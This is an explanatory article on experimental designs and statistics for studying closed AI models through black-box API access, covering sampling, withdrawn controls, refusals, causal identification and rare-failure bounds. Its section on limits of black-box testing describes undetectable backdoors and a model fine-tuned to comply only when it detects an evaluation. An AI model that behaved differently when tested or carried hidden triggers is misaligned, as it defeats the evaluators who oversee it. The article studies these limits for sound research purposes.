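# Experimental designs for studying closed AI models through black-box API access

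## What a researcher can set and observe through an API

A closed model is a language model whose weights and activations outsiders cannot obtain. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are all closed. Outsiders use them through an application programming interface (API). A program sends a request over the internet, and the company's computers run the model and return an answer. To run an experiment, a researcher changes something in the request, sends it many times and records the answers. The experiments an outsider can run therefore depend on which settings the company exposes, and all three companies withdrew some settings in 2026.

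Researchers classify access by how much of the system it exposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to choose queries and observe the system's behaviour, but not its inner workings. It classes log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next pieces of text) as grey-box access. A broader definition suits commercial APIs better. It counts any access without weights or activations as black-box, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning (further training of the model on a customer's data). White-box access means access to weights, activations or gradients (measures of how a small change to each weight would change the output).

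Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because they can attribute query results unambiguously to the system that produced them and can repeat the same test after the company changes its training methods. They concede that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. When a researcher queries a language model through an API, the system that produces the answer includes a good deal besides the model.

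### One request from end to end

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a fictional applicant's first name affects a model's decision to grant a loan. The researcher's program sends a model name, a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), the applicant's details and some settings. The provider may add text of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe two examples. With one version of the code execution tool, the model receives notice of a 90-second time limit, and under a "task budget" it receives a running countdown of tokens. A provider can also add instructions that it never publishes, and the API's response does not list them.

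Software called a tokenizer then splits the combined text into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model handles as units. Tokenizers differ between models. The one that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30 percent more tokens for the same text than earlier ones, so an answer limit of 500 tokens allows less text on the newer models.

For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, written z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

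p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Suppose the loan question leaves three serious candidates for the first token of the answer: "Yes" with a score of 2, "No" with 1 and "It" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At T = 0.5 "Yes" rises to 87 percent and "It" falls to 2, while at T = 2 "Yes" falls to 51 percent and "It" rises to 19. The logarithm of the odds between two tokens equals the difference of their scores divided by T. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a researcher can recover only the differences between scores from them.

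Two more settings can remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-K keeps only the K most probable tokens, and top-P keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to P. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-P of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C. At a temperature of 1, the model then picks A 60 percent of the time. Google Cloud applies top-K first, then top-P, then the temperature draw. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, although the company warns that answers can still vary somewhat. Setting a seed, the number that starts the random draw, doesn't guarantee the same response either; Google Cloud promises only a best effort.

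The system adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the loop repeats until the model ends its answer or reaches a limit. In this loop, current models usually generate reasoning text before the answer. Claude Opus 5 returns this reasoning as empty blocks unless the caller requests a summary, and Anthropic bills for the reasoning tokens either way. Since May 2026, the response has also included a count of these tokens, so a researcher can measure the reasoning's length without being able to read it.

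Safety filters surround this loop. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers (separate programs that sort text into allowed and disallowed) check both the request and the answer as the model generates it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes another kind of check on GPT-6 Astra, in which systems monitor for misalignment asynchronously (outside the exchange itself) and raise alerts.

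| Stage | What the researcher sets | What the researcher observes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt, messages, tools | Length of the input in tokens | Unpublished text from the provider |
| Scores and draw | Temperature and top-P, where the model accepts them | Log-probabilities, where the service offers them | Raw scores, weights, activations |
| Reasoning | Level of effort | Token count, sometimes a summary | On Claude Fable 5, the full text |
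| Filters | On some Claude models, a fallback model | On Claude, a refusal label and its category | The classifiers and their thresholds |
| Delivery | Model name, length limit | The text and the reason it stopped | Serving software and hardware |

### The model and the endpoint

An endpoint is the network address and model name to which a program sends requests. Its responses depend on the model's weights, the serving software, filters and any hidden instructions, and each of these can change independently. The model behind a name can also change. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). A study that used the old name would have kept running without an error, but on a different model.

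The same model can also behave differently at two endpoints. Anthropic's API returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 sets a temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, accepts the request and ignores the setting. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own `reasoning.effort` setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who used that setting before then to test low against high effort was comparing two identical treatments, and a finding of "no effect" would have been due to OpenRouter's software.

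Some companies offer two versions of a model and restrict one to approved customers. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to all customers, but offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has "the same capabilities", only to organisations that pass its verification. Google Cloud has "cyber-permissive" variants of Gemini 4 for defensive security work by approved customers. A researcher with access to both versions could measure how far the versions' answers differ. Neither company says in its notes on these models that the weights are identical, so the researcher could not attribute a difference to the filters alone.

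A black-box experiment directly measures the behavior of an endpoint on a particular date. Researchers need a further argument to apply the result to the model's weights, and that argument depends on records of the provider, the model name, the date, every setting, and the text and metadata of every answer.

### Four instruments

The simplest method is sampling. The researcher sends the loan question 400 times and uses the share of yes answers to estimate the probability of a yes. If the true probability is one half, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Sampling works on every endpoint that returns text, and it measures the whole pipeline, including filters.

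Some services return log-probabilities, which let a researcher read a token's probability directly instead of estimating it from repeated samples. For example, a researcher can learn from one request that "Yes" had a probability of 0.67 as the first token, whereas estimating that figure closely by sampling would take hundreds of requests. Each set of log-probabilities applies to a single position in the text, so when an answer begins with reasoning, the probability of the first token is little evidence of the decision at the end.

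Researchers can use the system prompt to change the conditions under which the model answers. For example, half of the requests might include an instruction to follow fair-lending law and the other half a neutral instruction of equal length, with the two kinds sent in random order. All three companies let researchers set the system prompt, and most experiments on current closed models depend on it.

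Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The researcher uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the researcher compares the copy with the original without seeing the weights of either. Because the experimental treatment is the training data, this method can address how a behaviour arises, which prompting alone cannot settle.

### Controls on current models in late 2026

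The table is based on the providers' own documentation up to November 2026, except for log-probabilities at Google. For those, it relies on users' reports of errors or missing values on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the forum threads *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* and *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*.

| Control | OpenAI (GPT-6 family) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
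|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-P | Only with reasoning effort `none`, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support | Error for non-default values from Opus 4.7 on | Deprecated since 21 July 2026; no effect on 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Log-probabilities | Same condition as temperature | No such setting in the release notes from mid-March to November | Users report none on 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash |
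| Reasoning | `low` to `max`; off only on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Always on for Opus 5.5 and for Fable 5 and its successors | `low` is the minimum on Gemini 4 |
| Fine-tuning | No new jobs after 6 January 2027 | No such service in the release notes from mid-March to November | Gemini 3.8 Flash, generally available since 20 November |
| Filters | Asynchronous misalignment monitoring on GPT-6 Astra | Classifier refusals with a category; optional fallback model | Cyber-permissive variants for approved customers |

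Providers have withdrawn the most API controls from their strongest models. Researchers can still set a temperature and read log-probabilities on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends for high-volume work, but they can do neither on GPT-6 Astra. The previous generation had no such gap in reasoning effort, since OpenAI supported the `none` setting on GPT-5.6. Findings from the smaller models may hold for the larger ones, but nobody outside the company can check with these tools.

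Providers also differ in how they handle settings they no longer support. On Claude the request fails, and Anthropic removed the three sampling parameters from version 1.0 of its Python software. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Ignoring a setting is worse for an experimenter than returning an error, because a comparison of five temperatures would run to the end and show no effect when all five groups had run at the same setting. Google Cloud says that Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon return an error when a request sets a thinking budget, but it doesn't say how they handle temperature. A researcher can test whether temperature has an effect by sending one open-ended prompt a few hundred times at each end of the range and comparing how varied the answers are.

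### What the withdrawn controls made possible

Temperature 0 gave evaluators a nearly repeatable answer, the model's most probable continuation. By changing the temperature, they could test whether a behaviour was among the model's likely answers or in the tail of the distribution. If an insulting reply to a loan applicant appears at temperature 1 and disappears at 0.5, it probably depends on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Top-K and top-P allowed the same test by cutting off the tail. Without these settings, researchers can sample only from the default distribution and need more requests to get precise estimates. If a behaviour occurs in one answer out of a thousand, it takes about 3,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once.

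Prefill let the researcher write the opening words of the model's answer, which the model then continued. A fixed opening such as "My decision is" made the verdict the next token, so the researcher could count it or read its probability. An opening that agreed to a harmful request showed whether a refusal depended on the first few words. A researcher could also write a line of reasoning with a deliberate error and see whether the conclusion followed the error. Claude Fable 5 returns an error for any prefill, and Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model of October 2026, can do the same. A researcher can put the same words in the user's message, but the model then receives them as someone else's text, so the experiment measures something different.

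Researchers can compare a model with and without reasoning if the API lets them turn reasoning off. Claude Opus 5 allows this at effort levels up to `high`, but the comparison is imperfect because, as Anthropic notes, the model occasionally writes tool calls as plain text or leaves internal tags in its answer when reasoning is off. On models that always reason, researchers can only compare effort levels. The same effort label also means different things on Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, because Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level. If a request does not mention reasoning, it runs without reasoning on Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5, so a researcher who switches from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 by changing only the model name also turns reasoning on.

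Researchers used the full text of a model's reasoning to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and to check whether the stated reasons matched the answer. The API never returns this raw text for Claude Fable 5. A summary of the reasoning that mentions a test is evidence of evaluation awareness, but a summary without such a mention doesn't show that the model was unaware, because it may have left the remark out. Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer may be refused, because with Fable 5 Anthropic added a refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests it blocks under its terms against reverse engineering and duplicating outputs.

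Researchers have also lost some control over longer conversations, though this has had less attention. To test whether the applicant's name affects a decision ten turns later, a researcher would change the name in the first turn and keep everything after it fixed, including the model's reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.2, the API returns an error if a request includes reasoning blocks that come after a changed part of the conversation. Replication by other laboratories is also harder. Reasoning blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. When another laboratory replays the conversation, the API drops the blocks and the request still succeeds. That laboratory would then be testing a model without its earlier reasoning, and nothing in the returned text would show this.

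APIs have also gained some controls. Claude Opus 4.8 and several later models accept a system message in the middle of a conversation, so a researcher can randomise when an instruction arrives as well as what it contains. OpenAI now lets researchers change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation on GPT-6. Both additions help experiments on instructions and timing, but neither restores access to the probabilities.

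### Refusals and fallback models

When a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and may name a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "reasoning_extraction". A model can also decline in its own words, but that answer normally arrives as ordinary text, so a researcher can use the stop reason to record the two kinds of refusal separately.

Leaving out blocked requests can create an apparent effect that the model does not have. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 requests under each of two prompt wordings. If the classifier blocks only harmful cases, 100 under wording A and 10 under wording B, then 11 percent of the returned answers are harmful under A (100 of 900) and 19 percent under B (190 of 990). The classifier causes this entire difference. Including every request in the denominator gives 10 and 19 percent,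 which correctly describes the endpoint but still does not measure the model's behavior.

Anthropic's API has a fallback option that reruns refused requests on another model. In "default" mode, Anthropic picks that model according to the category of the refusal. For example, requests that Claude Opus 5 refuses on cybersecurity grounds can go to Claude Opus 4.8. This helps businesses that need some answer to every request, but in an experiment it means that an older model answers the most sensitive prompts, and only those. Fallback is off unless the caller turns it on, and for research it should normally stay off. When fallback launched, the Message Batches API, which processes large sets of requests at once, did not support it, so the same study could have used two models when run live and one when run as a batch.

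## What queries can identify in principle

More requests make an estimate more precise, but they cannot answer every question about a closed model. Statisticians call a quantity identified if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine its value. Submitting the same loan application to an endpoint an unlimited number of times would show exactly how often the endpoint approves it, but not which part of the model's training produced that rate.

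What requests reveal directly is a probability distribution. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat a model as a function that turns an input into a distribution over possible answers, and each request draws one answer from it. For a commercial API, the definition also needs the endpoint and the period:

P(y | x, e, t)

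In principle, queries can identify the probability that endpoint e returns answer y to input x during period t, where x covers everything in the request, including the system prompt and the settings. In practice, nobody can estimate the whole distribution, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible answers of just ten tokens. Researchers therefore choose a summary of the answer, such as whether it approves a loan.

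### The average effect of changing an input

Statisticians define the effect of a change with potential outcomes, a model that Holland (1985), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits to Donald Rubin's work of 1974. Take one request at one moment. Let Y(1) be the result if the applicant has name A and Y(0) the result if the applicant has name B, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average effect of the name is

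τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E means the average over all requests in the study. Each request carries only one name, so the researcher never sees both results for the same request. Random assignment gets around this. If a coin toss W decides the name, the requests with name A are a random sample of all the requests, and their approval rate estimates the average of Y(1). The same holds for name B, so that

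E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = τ

Suppose the endpoint approves 232 of 400 requests with name A and 200 of 400 with name B. The estimated effect is 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 15. A single pair of answers would be almost useless because, as Rauba and colleagues point out, two answers can differ by chance alone. If the true approval rate were 50 percent under both names, half of all pairs would disagree.

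A researcher with an API can also estimate the effect of a name on a single loan file, by sending that file hundreds of times under each name. Researchers who study people can't do the same with a drug, because a patient who has taken it cannot go back and not take it. Estimates for single files are useful when effects cancel out. If name A raises approvals by 20 points for half the files and lowers them by 20 for the rest, the average effect τ is zero, and the researcher can detect the problem only by examining files separately.

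Some studies send two versions of each prompt and compare the answers. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment on whether politeness changes the length of an answer. The researchers sorted prompts into polite and non-polite, rewrote each one into its opposite, and sent both versions at the same time to two separate GPT-4-Turbo APIs. This pairing prevents differences between prompts or sending times from affecting the comparison, provided that both APIs serve the same model.

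An average can also hide a change in the distribution. If name A always leads to an offer of $10,000, and name B leads to $5,000 or $15,000 with equal odds, the average effect is zero even though the two names never produce the same offer. Rauba and colleagues therefore test whether the distributions of answers differ. They draw an equal number of answers to the original and the edited prompt and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare how similar the answers to the original prompt are to one another with how similar they are to the answers to the edited prompt. Without sending further requests, they shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a gap chance produces.

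A gap well above those produced by shuffling is evidence that the edit changed the answers. A small gap is weaker evidence, since the test detects only differences that show up in the embedding. Shuffling is also valid only if the order of the answers carries no information. If a researcher sends all the original prompts on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, any change to the endpoint in between will look like an effect of the edit.

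### Assumptions behind the result

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines when a model's answers can stand in for those of human participants in an experiment. It defines the model's answer as a random variable for a fixed model, prompt template and set of decoding settings. It treats the stable unit treatment value assumption as true by construction in the simulated sample. Under this assumption, one unit's treatment does not affect another's result, and the treatment has only one version. Treating the assumption as true is reasonable for a model running on the researcher's own computer, but on a commercial API the researcher fixes only the model's name and some settings.

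If the provider changes the endpoint partway through a study, random assignment still gives a valid estimate of the average effect across the old and new versions, weighted by the number of requests each version answered. The researcher can estimate the effect on each version separately only if they know when the change happened.

Carry-over between requests is easier to prevent. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes current models as stateless, meaning they keep no internal memory, so earlier requests normally don't affect a request in a fresh conversation. Carry-over can still occur if the researcher puts several loan files into one conversation, leaves a memory feature on, or lets one run read files that another has written. It would also occur if a provider tightened its filters for an account after a series of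 suspicious requests, and starting a fresh conversation would not remove that effect.

The treatment must be well defined, which is difficult with text because every edit changes incidental features of the wording along with the intended attribute. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment. Random assignment identifies the effect of replacing one string of text with another. If the strings are names chosen to signal ethnicity, a researcher can call this "the effect of ethnicity" only after showing that nothing else about the names affects the model's output.

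### Inputs, training and internal mechanisms

In 1986, Holland restricted causes to things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment (quoted in the online notes *Causes*). An outsider controls the prompt, the instructions, the order of the examples, the available tools and the level of reasoning effort, so all of these meet the condition. Under the assumptions above, queries identify their effects.

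Training also meets Holland's condition, but only the company can assign it. Suppose approvals rise by 10 points between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and a researcher suspects that new training against discrimination is the reason. The two models may also differ in size, training data and filters, and they do differ in whether they reason by default. If the suspected training has effect a and everything else has effect b, queries identify only the sum, a + b = 10. The results fit a = 10 and b = 0 just as well as a = −5 and b = 15, and more requests only make the estimate of the sum more precise. Separating a from b requires two models that differ only in this training. An outsider can create such a pair only by fine-tuning, which would show the effect of the added training rather than the effect of what the company did.

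Queries can narrow down the possible explanations of a model's internal mechanism, but they don't identify the mechanism itself. Any correct explanation must reproduce the observed answers, so a finding that the name affects approvals rules out every mechanism that ignores names. The model may still be inferring ethnicity from the name or responding to unusual spelling. Further queries using names in which spelling and ethnicity vary separately would help decide between the two.

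Different mechanisms can give the same answers as each other on every possible input. For example, a model might approve a loan whenever monthly income is at least three times the repayment. It could divide income by the repayment and check whether the result is at least 3, or subtract three times the repayment from income and check that the result is not negative. For any positive repayment the decisions are identical, so no query can distinguish these mechanisms, and log-probabilities don't help if both attach the same probabilities to their answers. A researcher with access to the activations could distinguish them, because only the model that divides stores a ratio that can be overwritten to change the decision.

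### What one answer would have been under another prompt

An applicant rejected by a model may want to know whether that particular response would have been different under another name. The response is a single random draw, and researchers disagree about whether the applicant's question has an answer.

An example adapted from *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) shows the difficulty. Suppose an endpoint approves a file 30 percent of the time under name A and 50 percent under name B. Treat the verdict as one draw by the sampler, the software that picks tokens at random, and imagine the sampler has 100 equally likely states. The table shows how many states produce each combination of verdicts under two possible mechanisms.

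| Verdicts in a given state | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval under both names | 0 | 30 |
| Approval under A only | 30 | 0 |
| Approval under B only | 50 | 20 |
| Refusal under both names | 20 | 50 |

Both mechanisms lead to approval in 30 of the 100 states under name A and in 50 under name B, so they produce the same data however many requests the researcher sends. They differ in how often an applicant refused under name A would have been approved under name B. The model refuses the applicant under name A in 70 states. Name B would have brought approval in 50 of those 70 states (71 percent) under mechanism 1, but in only 20 (29 percent) under mechanism 2. These are the highest and lowest values that the two approval rates allow.

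Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the question has no determinate answer until someone specifies how the sampler works. They specify it with a method known as Gumbel-Max. For every token t in the vocabulary, the sampler adds a random number u_t, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the token's probability p_t, and it picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = argmax over t of (log p_t + u_t)

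The software finds out what the answer would have been by changing the text and reusing the same random numbers. This method has counterfactual stability, which means that the original token stays in place unless its probability falls relative to that of some other token. For example, if "A" had a probability of 0.6 and "B" had 0.4, and the sampler chose "A", changing the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 leaves "A" in place. In the loan example, everyone approved under name A would also have been approved under name B. This is mechanism 2, under which the refused applicant would have had a 29 percent chance of approval with name B.

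The team tested the method on two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated the rest of each answer. The new text stayed closer to the old text when they reused the original random numbers than when they drew fresh ones. Counterfactual stability makes this likely, so the result shows that the software works as intended, but not that it has found the one correct counterfactual.

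In another test, Llama generated census records for 114 fictional people. The researchers then changed the sex in each record and regenerated the income with the same random numbers. Most incomes stayed the same or fell when the sex changed from male to female, and stayed the same or rose when it changed from female to male, although the original median incomes of the two sexes were equal. A randomised experiment with fresh random numbers could also identify the average effect of sex on income. Reusing the random numbers adds a comparison for each record, but the result depends on the choice of sampler.

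An outsider cannot apply this method to a closed endpoint, because it requires control of the sampler. A fixed seed isn't enough when the researcher changes a word partway through an answer, since the rerun starts at a different point in the sequence of random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that infers the random numbers afterwards from the observed text, but it too relies on the Gumbel-Max model. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that, as a side effect of working token by token, the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose.

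Beckers rejects the premise that the counterfactual answer depends on the sampler. If the sampler's details counted and the software took its seed from the clock, the answer to "what would the model have answered to the other prompt?" could change from day to day. Beckers considers this irrelevant to what people mean by the model. He treats each token as truly random and proves that the counterfactual distribution is the ordinary distribution of answers to the other prompt, so one can find it by sending that prompt. The refused applicant would have had a 50 percent chance under name B.

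He also argues that counterfactual stability is a bias, useful for some purposes and harmful for others. If 1,000 answers are equally likely under both prompts, stability means the model must always repeat its original answer. The Gumbel-Max method adds a further distortion. In an example with three answers, it gives two of them probabilities of 35 and 65 percent, while the model's own probabilities are 40 and 60 percent.

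Anyone with an API key can use Beckers's definition, but his 50 percent is just the approval rate under name B, calculated without using the fact that the model refused this applicant. It is a sound forecast for a new request. Using it to explain the past refusal requires assuming that nothing about the original draw would have carried over. A researcher who doesn't want to make that assumption can report the two approval rates and the range from 29 to 71 percent.

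### Failures that never appear in the sample

Safety tests often look for behaviour so rare that the sample may contain no cases of it. If a failure has probability p and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing none in n queries is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 queries produce no failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many queries it takes to see a failure of known probability. A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 takes 1,000 queries on average to appear, and a tester needs 4,606 queries for a 99 percent chance of seeing it.

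An upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate still allows almost 1,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily requests, which can do a lot of harm. A tester would need about three million queries without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The choice of presumption matters most for small tests. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, a run of 300 queries would contain no failures 74 percent of the time. A run with no failures would therefore give a regulator no reason to abandon the initial presumption, whether it was that the rate is below 0.1 percent or that it is 0.1 percent or higher.

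The calculation also requires independent queries. Sending 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 30 situations. If the failure depends on the situation, 30 prompts without a failure put an upper limit of about 10 percent on the share of situations that trigger it. The tester must also recognise failures. If an automated grader misses half of them, the upper limit doubles.

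Above all, the limit applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the queries. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows all winter. A tester can extend the limit to real use only by knowing something about how the distribution of real inputs differs from the test distribution. If no type of input is more than 200 times as common in use as in the test, the limit of 0.1 percent becomes 20 percent. The data provide no limit for types of input that never occur in the test.

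### Proofs about the limits of black-box testing

Srivastava turns the snow example into a theorem. A safe model and an unsafe model give identical answers except on certain trigger inputs. These make up a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs in real use, and L is the difference in failure rates between trigger inputs and all others. After m random test queries, any estimate of the failure rate in real use has an expected error, for at least one of the two models, of no less than

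(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

A model might fail on every input with a certain trigger and on no others. If the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs but half of all inputs in use, a test of 1,000 queries misses it about 90 percent of the time. The answers in those tests look the same whether the true failure rate in use is zero or 50 percent, and the theorem implies an error of at least 11 percentage points.

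Testers can also choose each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the trigger inputs are scattered at random, but his lower bound on the error is then only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers. He acknowledges that the bound is so small because random scattering makes the trigger as rare in use as in the test. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adaptive testers miss large risks.

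The stronger results come from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can build in a backdoor, a behaviour triggered by secretly altered inputs, that no tester with limited computing time can detect by queries alone. The proof assumes that standard cryptographic problems are hard to solve. The limit is computational, since the backdoor does affect the endpoint's distribution of answers and a tester who could try every input would find it.

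Srivastava adds a version in which people who use the model hold a secret key. Each input has two halves, and the model misbehaves when one half is a scrambled form of the other. Users with the key can produce a matching pair every time, while a tester without it has almost no chance of doing so. The result fails if the tester can run the scrambling function, because the tester could then reveal the behaviour by entering any text with its scrambled form. Srivastava notes that these are worst cases and do not imply that ordinary training produces such models.

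Srivastava's single-author preprint also claims that white-box access removes the barrier. The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples for a tester who has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internals and flags trigger inputs with some accuracy. But Srivastava gives only the white-box tester a sample of inputs from real use. A black-box tester with that sample could run the model on the inputs and count the failures. By the same inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 inputs would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, while his white-box formula gives about 62,000 for a fairly accurate probe. The theorem shows the value of realistic inputs but provides little evidence about the value of seeing inside the model.

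Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what tests can verify that does not rely on cryptography. He calls a hypothesis about a model's alignment verifiable if no rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of test results. This condition can fail when models can recognize evaluations, because a model that always complies and one that complies only when it detects signs of a test can produce identical results. More tests with the same signs cannot distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, and it does not apply if the model has no information that distinguishes the test from ordinary use. To show that such a model can exist, he fine-tuned the small open model Llama-3.2-3B so that it complied perfectly when the text openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. Because he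 trained the model to behave this way, the demonstration is not evidence of how often commercial training produces the behaviour.

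## Randomised experiments on prompts and system prompts

The effect of changing a prompt is the easiest effect to estimate through queries. The researcher writes two versions of each prompt that differ in only one factor, such as the applicant's first name in a loan file, sends all the versions in random order and compares the answers.

### How many prompts and how many answers

Chance affects the result in two ways. The name may matter more for some loan files than for others, and the answers to any one file vary from draw to draw. Suppose a study has N files and collects k pairs of answers on each, with one answer under each name. The variance of the estimated average effect is

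variance = (σ_B² + σ_W² / k) / N

Here σ_B², the between-prompt variance, measures how much the true effect differs from file to file. σ_W², the within-prompt variance, is the variance of the difference between two single answers to the same file. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Take a between-prompt variance of 0.04 and a within-prompt variance of 0.40. The first means that the effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across files. The second is typical of yes-or-no decisions when the endpoint approves about 72 percent of the time under either name. A budget of 4,000 requests then gives these standard errors:

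| Files | Pairs of answers per file | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.015 |

Sampling more files is better than collecting more answers per file. Even an unlimited number of answers on 200 files would lower the standard error only to 0.014, because 200 files are a small sample of all the files the endpoint might receive.

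New files may cost money to write or check, which changes the best choice. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest at

k = √[(σ_W² / σ_B²) × (cost of a new file / cost of a pair of answers)]

With the variances above, a researcher should collect about three pairs per file if a new file costs as much as one pair, and about ten if it costs as much as ten pairs. With only one pair per file, the researcher cannot estimate the effect on that file or separate the two variances, so a pilot study needs at least two pairs per file.

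Many studies, even well-designed ones, wrongly analyse repeated answers as if each came from a new prompt. With 200 files and ten pairs each, that mistake gives a standard error of 0.015 instead of 0.020. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the smaller figure would contain the true effect only about 85 percent of the time.

### Placebo edits

An edit to a prompt is a compound treatment if it changes incidental wording along with the factor of interest, and a larger sample doesn't separate their effects. To measure how much the wording alone matters, a researcher can test a second edit that changes the wording but should have no effect, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

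In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the gender words in 919 medical exam questions, each of which describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis. They left out questions in which the patient's gender was medically relevant. The swap changed 14.9 percent of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's answers). When GPT-5.2 instead reworded one randomly chosen sentence and left the gender alone, 14.1 percent of the answers changed. The difference is about seven questions out of 919, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.27), so the 14.9 percent figure is not strong evidence of gender bias.

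A 70-billion-parameter model gave a different result, which appears only in the paper's appendix. The gender swap changed 7.4 percent of its answers and the rewording changed 6.0 percent, a small difference that is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). The experiment therefore shows that a raw flip rate (the share of answers that change) exaggerates the effect of gender, but not that gender has no effect.

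The placebo has to be about as large as the edit under study. In a test on medical advice, Yang and colleagues found that rewording 5 percent of a text's tokens changed 6 percent of a model's answers to one question, while rewording 60 percent changed 14 percent. They therefore measured the share of tokens each edit altered and had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times per text to write a placebo that altered the same share. In one patient's 58-token question about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed a single token, so the placebo also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

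The test compares the two edits on the same text. Let p_i be the original prompt, p_i′ the version with the gender swap and p_i″ the reworded version, and let d measure the distance between the distributions of answers to two prompts:

Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″)

A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average of Δ_i is above zero. Pairing helps because almost any edit can change the answer to some borderline medical cases. The distances in these experiments come from token probabilities, which many closed endpoints don't return. Flip rates need only text. To compare them, Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the cases, keeping both edits of a case together, and checked how often the gender swap had the higher flip rate.

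They used this method to reanalyse MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions on which an earlier study had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to visit a clinic, and whether to order tests or a referral. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or added expressive language. Testing each combination of model, question and edit on five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for multiple testing, all for expressive language on the smaller model.

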